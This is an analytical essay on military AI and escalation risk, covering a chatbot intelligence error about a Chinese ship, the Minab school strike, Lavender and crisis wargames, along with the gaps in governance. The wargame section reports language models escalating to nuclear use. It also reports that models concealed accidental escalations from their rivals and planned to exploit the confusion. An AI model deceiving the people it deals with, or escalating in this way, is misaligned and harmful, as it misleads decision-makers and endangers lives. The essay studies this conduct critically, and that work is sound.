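The Pentagon was also pushing people to use these tools quickly. It announced a strategy in January to spread AI across the department, while its office for the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. Several veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI increases the pressure on analysts to produce reports fast, and one source said it lets people reach a bad idea faster. The officials also said that younger analysts who are used to the tools may trust them too readily.

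It is not certain that this was an expected error. There may have been a malfunction, for example if the software that fetches documents for the chatbot retrieved another ship's records. Also, nobody has published how often such tools misread a manifest. The Maritime Executive notes that the newest models make up less information than older ones, though analysts may check less as a result.

The present evidence suggests that the chatbot made a familiar, expected kind of mistake, and that the organisation had no reliable check to keep it from leading to a military operation until somebody looked again at the last moment.

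### Would a boarding have started a war?

One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". That is one person's judgement, and war would have followed only if the boarding party had gone aboard, Beijing had answered with force, and Washington had responded in kind. The Maritime Executive makes the more modest claim that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a significant diplomatic incident.

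In 1993, the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The American navy shadowed the ship for weeks, until an inspection in a Saudi port found none of the chemicals. China protested angrily but did not use force. This suggests that a false accusation against a Chinese ship need not lead to fighting, and that American intelligence agencies could make such an accusation without a chatbot. But China had agreed to the inspection, and its navy was far weaker then. An armed boarding during a war would have tested China's restraint more severely.

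Boarding the ship would have been deliberate, because the report described it as Chinese and the commanders were ready to board it anyway. It would still have been accidental escalation in the sense used here if their aim was to stop a nuclear shipment and not to confront China. There was no such shipment, so they would have taken a serious risk for nothing.

### Reactions in Washington and Beijing

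Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered CNN's questions. Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, quickly asked for an investigation by inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs. According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, they wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, that the agencies had put faster AI adoption ahead of effective governance. *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, adds that the senators wanted the watchdogs to have unrestricted access to records of any similar cases not yet public.

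The senators also wrote that strong professional standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No agency that uses chatbots could meet this standard if it were taken literally. More practically, the senators argued that such errors matter most when a report may lead to an attack on a nuclear-armed adversary. An agency could reasonably require much more checking for those reports than for others.

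No official account of the incident has become public. Two weeks after CNN's article, Keating still could not say how officials had discovered the error.

Chinese reactions were fairly restrained. 看看新闻全球眼's *美军被AI假情报误导险突袭中国船* (2026), a short Chinese news item, noted that the American authorities had not responded and that nobody had identified the ship. Feng (2026) quoted two Chinese analysts and no officials in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, published in the state-run Global Times. Shen Yi of Fudan University argued that the two countries need ways to keep technological failures from turning into security crises, and that this would not require sharing algorithms or military models. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, recommended checking information against several sources.

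China's Defence Ministry criticised the American military's use of AI in March. TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* quotes its spokesperson, Jiang Bin, warning against "allowing AI to excessively affect war decisions". Jiang spoke months before CNN's article, so he was not responding to the ship incident. It is unclear whether Beijing knew in the spring that American forces were preparing to board the ship. If Chinese officers had noticed the aircraft, they could not have known that a chatbot's mistake was the cause.

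### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story, reports that the strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. This strike too began with bad information that nobody corrected before it reached the people with the weapons, though it did not bring the United States and China into conflict.

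In July, 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote a letter demanding the results of the military's inquiry and summarising what the press had learned about it. As early as 2019, an analyst noted that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school, but entered the remark in a digital tool that was not connected to the database the military uses to develop targets. Others reviewed the site several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database. Later reports alleged that the system also contained warnings about the age of the intelligence, and that people ignored them for "expediency". Military Times cites sources who told CNN that US Central Command created the coordinates from outdated data that the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied.

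People disagree about what part AI played in the deadly Iran school strike. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) relied on former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the bombing campaign. By October, Bloomberg was reporting that Pentagon investigators had found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an over-reliance on AI all contributed. The later account deserves more weight because it describes what the investigators found, but it too rests on press reporting, not on a published inquiry. The two accounts can be reconciled, because people left the database uncorrected and others may then have trusted software that drew on it.

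Outdated data can cause deadly targeting mistakes even without modern AI. In 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had meant to target a Yugoslav arms agency but got its location wrong, and the databases used to check for such errors still listed the embassy at its old address. Large protests followed in China, and Beijing suspended military contacts with Washington, but the two countries did not fight.

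AI may have made such an error more likely in 2026 by increasing the number of targets. American forces struck 1,000 or more on the first day, and each strike depended on someone having kept the target's entry up to date. Still, the attackers chose when the war began, and the senators pointed out that the administration had spent weeks planning it. If one analyst can recheck a target in an hour, 25 analysts could recheck 1,000 in a 40-hour week. This could have covered any target listed before the fighting started, though not those the software proposed afterward.

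The US military may not have had enough qualified targeting staff. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who used to run the Pentagon's AI centre, said the targeting career field had withered over two decades while the armed forces concentrated on counterterrorism. As early as 2017, he could barely find people to fill the posts. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites these remarks and adds that Shanahan saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

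Palantir has since upgraded Maven. Keating, citing Bloomberg, writes that the system should now review the underlying intelligence again before it recommends a target. This would help if the software can find a newer satellite image, but not if the only correct information is in an unconnected tool, as the 2019 remark was. If the reports about the ignored warnings are right, a hurried officer may ignore a better warning too. The upgrades could even encourage officers to check less, if they assume that Maven has already checked.

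The remedy is hard to judge while the inquiry into the Iran school strike remains secret. The military opened it in March and interviewed service members who had taken part in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Investigators reportedly submitted their findings in April. In October, senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. Both houses of Congress had drafted provisions to force the report's release. President Trump told reporters in June, "Mistakes are made. War is nasty," according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*.

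### Lavender and the 20-second check

It is unclear whether anyone checked the target at Minab shortly before the strike. In Gaza, people did check the software's output, but how carefully they did so is disputed. Lavender is an Israeli system that helps to identify suspected members of Hamas. Keating recounts a report by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine that early in the war, military personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's identifications, despite evidence that the system was wrong as much as 10% of the time. One officer told the magazine about spending roughly 20 seconds on each target.

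The Israeli military disputes this account. In 2024 it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The two accounts do not entirely contradict each other, because officers under pressure can spend just 20 seconds on an independent examination that the rules require.

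If the magazine is right, the wrong identifications were expected errors, because the people in charge knew roughly how often they happened. Out of every 1,000 people the system marked, up to 100 would have been marked wrongly. In 20 seconds, an officer might be able to confirm a name but could hardly find out whether the person belonged to Hamas. Human approval would therefore have removed very few errors, while making each decision look as though someone had examined it.

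The rubber-stamp reports seem to conflict with the experiments by Shereshevsky, Shandler and Gross, in which Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from software. But those participants judged hypothetical cases, whereas the officer who spoke to +972 was handling dozens of real targets a day soon after the Hamas attack of October 2023. With that workload, even a sceptic might have approved most of them. Records of how long each review took and how often officers rejected a target would settle much of the argument, but the Israeli military has not released them.

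## What do crisis games show about AI and escalation?

Researchers can't rerun a real crisis with different software, but they can repeat a crisis game, or wargame, with one detail changed. In these games, players face a scripted crisis and say what they would do. In recent years, researchers have also used language models as players. Games played by people show how people react to AI, such as a rival's, while games played by models show how the models behave. News reports often mix up the two kinds of results. The models' behavior matters if officers take advice from them, but it is not evidence of what a president or a general would do.

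### When a rival's AI is a mystery

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports on two games from early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They played for Green State, an invented country whose ally had a maritime dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons. The players did not know that the researchers had scripted Purple's moves to become more violent each round, whatever Green did.

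The researchers randomly split the players into two groups that differed only in what they knew about Purple's AI. One group received an intelligence estimate of its capabilities. The other group knew that Purple used AI but not how good it was or how much Purple's leaders relied on it.

In the first round, each player picked three responses from a menu of 24, ranging from quiet diplomacy to military pressure. The average intensity did not differ significantly between the groups, but informed players chose the mildest options more often (10 times against 4), while uninformed players chose more medium-strength options (23 against 14). CSIS interprets the medium-strength choices as probing to find out what Purple could do.

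In the second round, Purple fired missiles at the ally's bases and killed four Green advisers. In the third, it attacked both countries, hit Green's early-warning radars and threatened to use nuclear weapons. The two groups gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation. But the uninformed players chose a significantly stronger conventional response, and argued that hitting hard would make up for what they didn't know. The informed players preferred limited strikes that left Purple a way to back down.

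CSIS's games cannot establish its conclusion that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it, because every player faced a rival that used AI. The games compared players who knew about the rival's AI with players who did not, and CSIS proposes adding a version in which the rival has no AI. With only about 15 players in each group, a standard test would also miss a fairly large difference (0.7 standard deviations) more than half the time. The lack of a significant difference in most comparisons is therefore weak evidence that the groups did not differ.

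The one significant difference could also be due to chance. CSIS reports at least six comparisons. If six independent comparisons each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The players in each group also talked to each other, so one persuasive player could have swayed several others. The result is plausible, because people often assume the worst about what they cannot see, but it needs to be repeated on a larger scale.

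In their discussions, both groups of players wanted to send more reconnaissance forces, although some players worried that Purple's warning software would mistake these for preparations for an attack. The informed group thought this unlikely, because software trained on past data would have many examples of reconnaissance missions and very few of wars, so it should rate war as improbable. This is a good argument about software that estimates the chance of war, but it doesn't apply to software that only labels aircraft, like the software on the strait, which mislabelled a cargo plane but never predicted an attack.

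According to DefenceTalk's summary of an earlier wargame, the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed their systems' level of autonomy to show resolve. The game gives stronger reason to worry about machines that can act by themselves than about software that only advises.

### Forgiving people and punishing machines

A country may react more harshly to an accident if it believes a machine was responsible. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence*, tested this in survey experiments with American national security experts. The experts thought that if a rival's weapon accidentally killed American troops, retaliation would be more deserved if the weapon used AI than if only human operators were involved. Just Security, apparently describing the same research, quotes one motive as a desire to "punish the rival for delegating lethal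 decision-making to a machine".

There is also a more practical reason to react this way. A navy can remove an officer who makes a terrible mistake, but a software flaw may exist on every ship that runs the software. Still, the experts were answering a survey about a hypothetical accident. Saying that an accident deserves retaliation is much easier than ordering it, and they faced no rival who could strike back.

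In a real crisis, the injured side would often have to guess the cause. When an officer has acted on a label produced by a decision-support program, even a full investigation may not give a clear answer, because both "human error" and "machine error" would be accurate.

The side that made a mistake has a reason to call it human error if it expects human error to be forgiven. Its rival knows this, and so has a reason to doubt the explanation. Suppose, using invented numbers, a government would retaliate after 20% of the accidents it blames on people and 40% of those it blames on machines. If it thinks machines cause half of a rival's accidents, it will retaliate after 30% of them. Once the rival is known to use AI everywhere, the government may blame machines for nearly all accidents and retaliate after nearly 40% of them, even if accidents are no more common and people still cause most of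 them.

If American forces had boarded the Chinese ship in the spring of 2026, telling Beijing that a chatbot had misread the cargo might therefore have made matters worse. This is a guess, because the experts in the study were American, the accident they considered involved a weapon and American deaths, and Chinese officials may see such errors differently.

Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg found that the experts were less likely to take military action when AI, rather than people, had analysed their own side's intelligence. Soldiers in the Israeli experiments were likewise less willing to approve a strike based on a machine's information. The commanders who prepared to board the Chinese ship had no chance to show this caution, because they apparently thought a person had done the analysis.

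### Experts and models in the same crisis

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues at Stanford gave the same crisis separately to people and to language models. They recruited 214 national security experts (107 in earlier versions of the study) and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president about an American aircraft carrier group facing many small Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

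In the first move, the teams recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers varied how accurate the weapon was and how well its crew had trained. The second move began after the president had used the weapon, whatever the teams had advised, and a misfire had killed Chinese militia members. The teams then had to respond to China, which either escalated or tried to preserve the status quo.

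Three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, played the same game by simulating whole teams of experts. Across the 21 possible actions, people and models chose broadly similar responses. GPT-3.5 showed no statistically significant difference from the experts on 16 actions, GPT-4 on 10, and GPT-4o, the most capable of the three, on only 9.

The models were not more violent than the experts in every way. All three were more inclined to hold fire unless fired upon, although GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon choose targets automatically. In the second move, the models did not consistently escalate more than people. Payne writes in a later study that this research found language models "significantly more aggressive" than people, but the paper concludes only that they can be more aggressive.

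The models' reactions to small changes in the briefing are more worrying. The researchers ran the game with and without the president's three priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation. Adding them made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire at Chinese vessels, and made GPT-4 and GPT-4o less likely to hold fire. Perhaps the models gave most weight to the first priority, protecting American lives. A staff officer who added the priorities to make a model more careful could have got the opposite result.

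The models were also poor at simulating disagreement. When Lamparth and colleagues told them that the players were all pacifists or all aggressive sociopaths, the choices did not change significantly. The researchers describe the simulated discussions as a "farcical harmony". A commander who asked such a model to simulate a debate among six advisers would mostly get the same opinion from each of them.

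Neither the accuracy of the AI weapon nor the training of its crew had a detectable effect on what the teams of human experts recommended. With only 48 teams, the study could have missed a modest effect. But if officers write similar rules for accurate and inaccurate weapons, publishing a tool's error rate will do little by itself to make its use safer.

In at least one other comparison, people were more aggressive than a model. *Artificial Instinct* (2024), from the National Security Institute, describes a game about a Taiwan Strait crisis that George Mason University hosted in December 2023. The human team was proactive and at times aggressive, while the AI's recommendations were consistently more reactive and defensive. One run of one game can't outweigh the Stanford study, but it is evidence against the idea that language models are always more warlike than people.

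### Nuclear crises between three models

Other researchers have run crisis games without human players. An early example is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* by Rivera and colleagues (2024). According to a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), they put five off-the-shelf models through simulated conflicts without human oversight and scored how escalatory their actions were. Several of the models tended to escalate. The scenarios were simple and the models are now out of date, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

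In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate crisis game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, every model assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next move, announced an intention, and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They could choose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities. Payne gave each action a number (100 for all-out conventional war, 450 for a first limited nuclear strike, 1,000 for full nuclear war), but the models saw only verbal descriptions.

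Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95%) and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76%. Full nuclear war occurred three times. The 95% figure may be slightly too high because it counts every action at 450 or above, including two, at 850 and 950, that are threats to attack cities rather than attacks. Payne mentions three cases in which a model made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so a few games might have been counted as nuclear use when no weapon was used. Even so, the models used nuclear weapons in most games.

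Deadlines changed one model's behaviour far more than the others'. Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit, and twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side holding more territory won. The table shows the average level of each model's actions and its wins against the other two models.

| | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline |
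|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 crossed the nuclear threshold in all eight of its games with a deadline, but in only one of its six games without a deadline (the six include a game against itself). Testing it only in crises without a deadline would therefore have made it look cautious. Its restraint also misled its rivals. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier failure to carry out its threats as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won.

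A deadline of 15 turns reduces the value of waiting. It does not give a model any less time to work out its next move, so the results don't show that models panic when they are short of time, as a frightened commander might. On the last turn of one game, GPT-5.2 was behind and wrote that there was "no future turn to recover", so restraint meant certain defeat. A move on the last turn also can't be punished later, because the game is over. In a real crisis, leaders usually have both less time to think and less to gain by waiting, but this study tests only the effect of having less to gain by waiting.

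The crises with deadlines also had more alarming stories. The models read in one briefing that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, the leaders were threatened with execution. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story, though GPT-5.2's behaviour changed in similar ways across several scenarios.

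### How often did the models back down?

Press reports give different figures for how often a model backed down after a rival's nuclear move, and the paper contains several. After 268 moves at the nuclear level, which included alerts and threats, the other side chose a milder action on the next turn 25% of the time. For moves at or above the first nuclear strike, the main text gives 18% and an appendix gives 14% (4 of 28 cases). These two figures may differ by only one case, since 5 of 28 is 18%.

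When these models de-escalated, they mostly just used less force than before. They never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, not even a symbolic gesture of restraint. The mildest action they took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times.

Payne finds the lack of concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming", but the game's scoring makes it less puzzling. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a side that got far enough ahead won outright. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but the score did not count civilian deaths, even in the millions. The models could not see the scoring formula, but they could see how territory had changed after each earlier turn. In such a game, a player who concedes usually loses territory and gains nothing that improves their score.

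### Accidents written into the rules

In 86% of the study's games (18 of 21), at least one accident caused unintended escalation. Payne built these accidents into the simulation, so the figure does not measure how often the models lost control of the crisis. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, there was a 5%, 10% or 15% chance that the program would replace it with one that was one to three steps more severe. The chance depended on how high the model itself had judged the risk of miscalculation.

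The 268 nuclear-level moves average about 13 per game. If each move had a 10% chance of an accident, about 75% of games would have at least one (1 − 0.9¹³), and with a 15% chance about 88% would. The rule would therefore produce roughly the same 86% whoever was playing, so the figure reflects how often Payne's program interfered rather than how often AI causes accidents.

The models' behavior after an accident is much more informative. When a side's action was unintended, the program told only that side and prompted it to consider telling its rival. No model ever did. Some planned to exploit the confusion, for example by letting the rival believe they were reckless. The rivals treated the accidents as deliberate aggression.

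Payne compares this to the common human bias of blaming other people's behaviour on their character rather than their circumstances. That may be part of the explanation, but the rivals also had little other evidence to judge by. Models in this game often deliberately did more than they had announced. At the middle and upper levels of escalation, Claude exceeded its announced intention in at least 60% of its moves. A rival that sees another such jump has good reason to think it is deliberate. Accidents by a real government that often bluffs would look deliberate for the same reason.

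The accident rule also caused two of the three full nuclear wars. In one, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning, and in the other a series of limited nuclear strikes that it described as "controlled". The program raised both to attacks on cities. Only Gemini chose full nuclear war deliberately. An unintended step does far more harm when the sides are already close to full nuclear war than when they are only exchanging diplomatic protests.

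### The game, the training or the model?

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the rules of such games cause much of the escalation. The researchers, from the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, had AI models play out a crisis between two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. At first the models set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. They avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. The researchers then gave one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models still found a way out of the crisis. Finally the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

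Only Red's instructions changed before the last version, so the goal is an obvious possible explanation. But League and Dawson ran each version just a few times and say they cannot tell which explanation is right. Unlike Payne's game, theirs set no goals and allowed a free choice of moves, and either difference could matter. They propose testing the two separately in a few hundred runs with a single version of one model.

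Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, blame the texts that models learn from. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts only in private meetings. A model trained on public documents would therefore learn about the threats but not the doubts.

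Payne expected a related objection, that the Cold War setting had primed the models to behave like Cold War leaders. Payne replies that each model played both countries and still behaved in its own way. This is good evidence that the setting did not dictate everything, but the setting could still have made all three models more warlike without removing the differences between them.

Payne's own results suggest that neither the rules nor the training texts fully explain the escalation. In one scenario about the trust of allies, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini went as far as threatening cities, and their game ended after 16 turns. The rules were identical, so something about the models must have mattered. The three companies presumably trained their models on many of the same books about strategy,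 so those books are a poor explanation for the difference. They could explain why all three models were willing to use nuclear weapons at all.

GPT-5.2's restraint may come from human feedback, a stage of training in which people reward answers they like. Payne suggests this but cannot confirm it without access to OpenAI's training data. But the same model became much more aggressive in games with a deadline, so its tendencies alone do not explain the results. Most likely, training gives each model certain tendencies, and the goal and the rules determine how strongly they show.

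The cause matters mainly because it affects the remedy. If the stated goal causes the escalation, headquarters can change how staff put questions to a model. If training causes it, developers would have to change the model itself, and researchers have already tried several ways to make models less escalatory. But blaming the stated goal is not very reassuring, because military staff give their tools goals all the time. An officer who asks how to win a border dispute is doing roughly what League and Dawson did in their last version.

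### Can models stand in for people?

Panda and Reddie also argue that it is a mistake to treat games between models as wargames. They see a wargame as a way to study human judgement, and players' later explanations of their choices can be as valuable as the choices themselves. Such games between models can show how models behave, but people still make the decisions about nuclear war. Panda and Reddie would rather use models to write scenarios, help run the game and analyse the notes.

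League and Dawson agree that such games reveal much more about models than about people, but they argue that people and AI will probably make future decisions together, so how models behave is worth studying too. Payne goes further, claiming that models could become a tool for exploring human crises if researchers first establish where models do and do not reason like people. Models can play thousands of games, far more than a group of generals would have time for.

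More games alone will not provide that check. A thousand runs of one model can measure its habits precisely, but they can't show whether people share them. Great powers have never fought a nuclear war, so there are no records of leaders' decisions in one to compare with the models' choices. Older history is a risky substitute because it is in the models' training data. In League and Dawson's games about Napoleon, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model that repeats history in this way might do well in a test on the Cuban missile crisis and still be useless in a new crisis.

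Payne's 95% figure is evidence that some models will readily propose nuclear use when a game rewards it, not a forecast of how often leaders would use nuclear weapons, with or without AI. Payne points out that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models would soon replace the three tested, which has since happened. The study also did not include the people who usually stand between an AI output and a military action, such as the analyst who rewrites the output or the officer who asks for a second source.

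We therefore still need to know how officers respond when an AI recommends escalation. The 2023 CSIS games did not test this, because they varied only what players knew about a rival's AI. Officers did see an AI's advice in a separate CSIS experiment, but the evidence from it is still second-hand and limited. Games that put people and models in the same crisis could provide more evidence. In November 2025, NATO defence attachés took part in a game with an AI-powered adversary, according to the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026). In a headquarters, though, a model would more often help the officers, summarising their reports and suggesting what to do next.

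## Why is this a problem of governance, and what do existing rules cover?

Whether a model's summary leads to a phone call or to a fleet leaving harbour depends mostly on decisions people made before the crisis: who may act on the summary, how much checking it needs first, how long a commander can wait, and whether analysts earn more praise for speed or for accuracy. Better software does not make these decisions, so the problem is one of governance, which means making them, writing them into rules and holding someone to them.

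The software at the radar station on the strait labels 400 civilian flights a day and gets one in 200 wrong, which makes 730 false "military" labels a year. If all those planes fly near the coast, fighters take off needlessly 730 times. Software ten times as accurate would cut this to 73. The air force could also keep the old software and have the duty officer phone the civilian controllers before each launch. If the call exposed 95% of the false labels, about 37 needless launches would remain, or about four with the better software as well. The call prevents more launches than the new software only if it exposes over 90% of the errors, so better software may well be the right first purchase, but its manufacturer has no authority to require the call.

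Rewards matter in the same way. If a headquarters counts reports but not corrections, an analyst who spends an hour checking a source looks slow, and no one sees the mistake the check prevented.

### What an approver needs

Keating suggests that people who find a human in the loop comforting have someone like Stanislav Petrov in mind. Petrov had his own reasons to doubt the alarm, a little time to think, and a way to tell his superiors it was false. Someone who lacks any one of these adds little protection by approving a decision.

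If the commander on the strait sees only the analyst's summary, and the summary repeats the software's label, the commander's approval adds no independent check. The admiral who approved the *Vincennes*'s request to fire was in this position, because he had only the ship's account. Extra time helps only if it is long enough to carry out the available check. Tuesday's duty officer could have doubted the label and still had to launch, because the procedure left no choice. Even an officer with formal permission to refuse may not use it if wrongly rejecting a real warning would end their career, while approving a false one would be following the rules.

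Suppose approvers have independent information about half of the errors that reach them, enough time to check half, and real freedom to refuse in half. If these three conditions are unrelated, approvers have all three for one error in eight. Giving everyone enough time would raise this to one in four. In practice the conditions are probably related. An officer may have all three on a quiet day and none in a crisis, so a good peacetime record of catching errors is weaker evidence of how the officer would do in a crisis than it seems.

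Human control of a military AI system also depends on understanding the system's operating limits, which takes rigorous testing and training, Owen Daniels of CSET told Oliverio. American practice seems to fall short. A source familiar with military policies told CNN, according to Hindustan Times, that there is "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop will prevent civilian casualties or attacks on friendly forces.

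### Ordinary mistakes, made faster

Sceptics can argue that these mistakes are ordinary human error, which AI merely speeds up. Schneider's remark about bad intelligence officers supports this view, as does the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which involved no chatbot. The sceptics are largely right about the kind of mistake. A sensible rule against unverified claims would apply whether the claim came from a chatbot or a tired colleague.

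But speed alone can defeat a safeguard that used to work. Suppose 20 analysts each write five reports a week, and two of those 100 reports contain a serious error. Reviewers who can check 100 reports a week read them all and, if they are good, catch both errors. If a chatbot lets the analysts write five times as much at the same error rate, there are ten errors in 500 reports. Reviewers who still check only 100, chosen at random, will find about two of the errors, and about eight will go out each week.

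AI also makes false confirmation more likely. Twenty tired analysts tend to make different mistakes, but if they ask the same model the same question, many may get the same wrong answer.

The objection therefore supports the claim that the problem is old more than the claim that it needs no new attention. Armed forces have always dealt with ordinary human error through organisational measures such as second signatures, rules about sources and limits on working hours. If AI multiplies the errors, someone has to decide whether to hire more reviewers or write fewer reports.

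### Better tools and honest percentages

Engineers are more hopeful. They argue that accurate tools that show their uncertainty would remove most of the danger, and their argument has considerable merit. An analyst who had read "55% military" instead of "military" on Thursday would probably have phoned someone. Better software could plausibly eliminate most false alarms in routine labelling.

However, the percentage still has to reach the commander. An analyst condensing forty reports may leave it out, as Thursday's analyst left out the origin of the label. The software's estimates of uncertainty are also least reliable when a situation differs from its training data, as a crisis usually does.

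Even a perfect percentage would not tell the commander what to do. Let *p* be the chance that an attack is coming, *L* the harm from leaving the fleet in harbour during a real attack, and *F* the harm from sending it out on a false alarm. Sending it out is the better choice if

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or *p* > *F* / (*F* + *L*).

If leaving the fleet unprepared for an attack would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the commander should act on any probability of attack above 10%. If a false alarm could itself start a war, the two harms may be equal, which would raise the threshold to 50%. A report that gives a 30% chance of attack would justify sending the fleet out in the first case but not in the second. Software may estimate the probability, *p*, but the harms, *F* and *L*, depend on what a government is willing to lose and on how the neighbour will react. Those are questions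 for political leaders, and if they haven't answered them beforehand, a commander will have to answer them in eight minutes.

### Four international and American rules

Governments most often cite four texts when they say that they have military AI under control. Only one, which is voluntary, clearly covers the work of analysts.

| | What it covers | Does it reach intelligence analysis and decision support? | Status |
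|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems | Only aids that are part of a weapon system | 2023 version; rewrite ordered in June 2026 |
| Political Declaration | Military AI generally | Yes | Voluntary |
| UN draft on autonomous weapons | Weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention | No | Draft, due before a conference in November 2026 |
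| US-China statement of 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No | Political statement, not a treaty |

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It sets requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but, according to Breaking Defense, does not ban any particular weapon. The 2012 text, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, lists malfunctions as a cause of unintended attacks, along with "human error" and "human-machine interaction failures", which describe the *Vincennes* disaster fairly well.

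The directive would have done little on Thursday, though. It covers systems such as Aegis and Patriot, including the parts that point out possible targets to an operator, but it doesn't cover chatbots or labelling software at a radar station that controls no weapon. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) describes a duty of care for people who authorise, direct or operate these weapon systems, but an analyst who summarises a screen does none of these things.

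On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives the deadline as early September. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth that a rapid update could put American and allied forces at risk, and asked what would offset any cut in testing or in commanders' use of their own judgement. In late July the update was still pending, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* asked for tighter definitions. It notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy treat them that way. Tighter definitions would help with weapons, but they would not bring intelligence reports under the directive.

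The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. It asks states to train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, so that they understand its limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". American officials have said that the term "military AI" here includes decision support and intelligence fusion, so the training clause applies to AI used in a radar station as well as to a chatbot.

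Training is a weak remedy for this mechanism, however. It may help the analyst, although a background in AI did not predict which West Point cadets followed wrong advice. It can't help a commander who doesn't know that a machine was involved. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) also points out that the declaration doesn't distinguish between using AI within a war and using it to decide whether to start one, and that it seems to address only the first. The paper adds that such frameworks describe the desired result without explaining how developers or users should reach it.

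The UN talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. A group of government experts there has worked on a draft about autonomous weapons and was due to report to a review conference in November 2026. The group decides by consensus, so a single state can block it. Neither the software on the strait nor a chatbot fits the draft's description of an autonomous weapon. A treaty on autonomous weapons would therefore not stop a false label from leading to a deliberate human order. There is still a practical case for keeping the talks this narrow, because states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 and would find it even harder to agree on every program in a headquarters.

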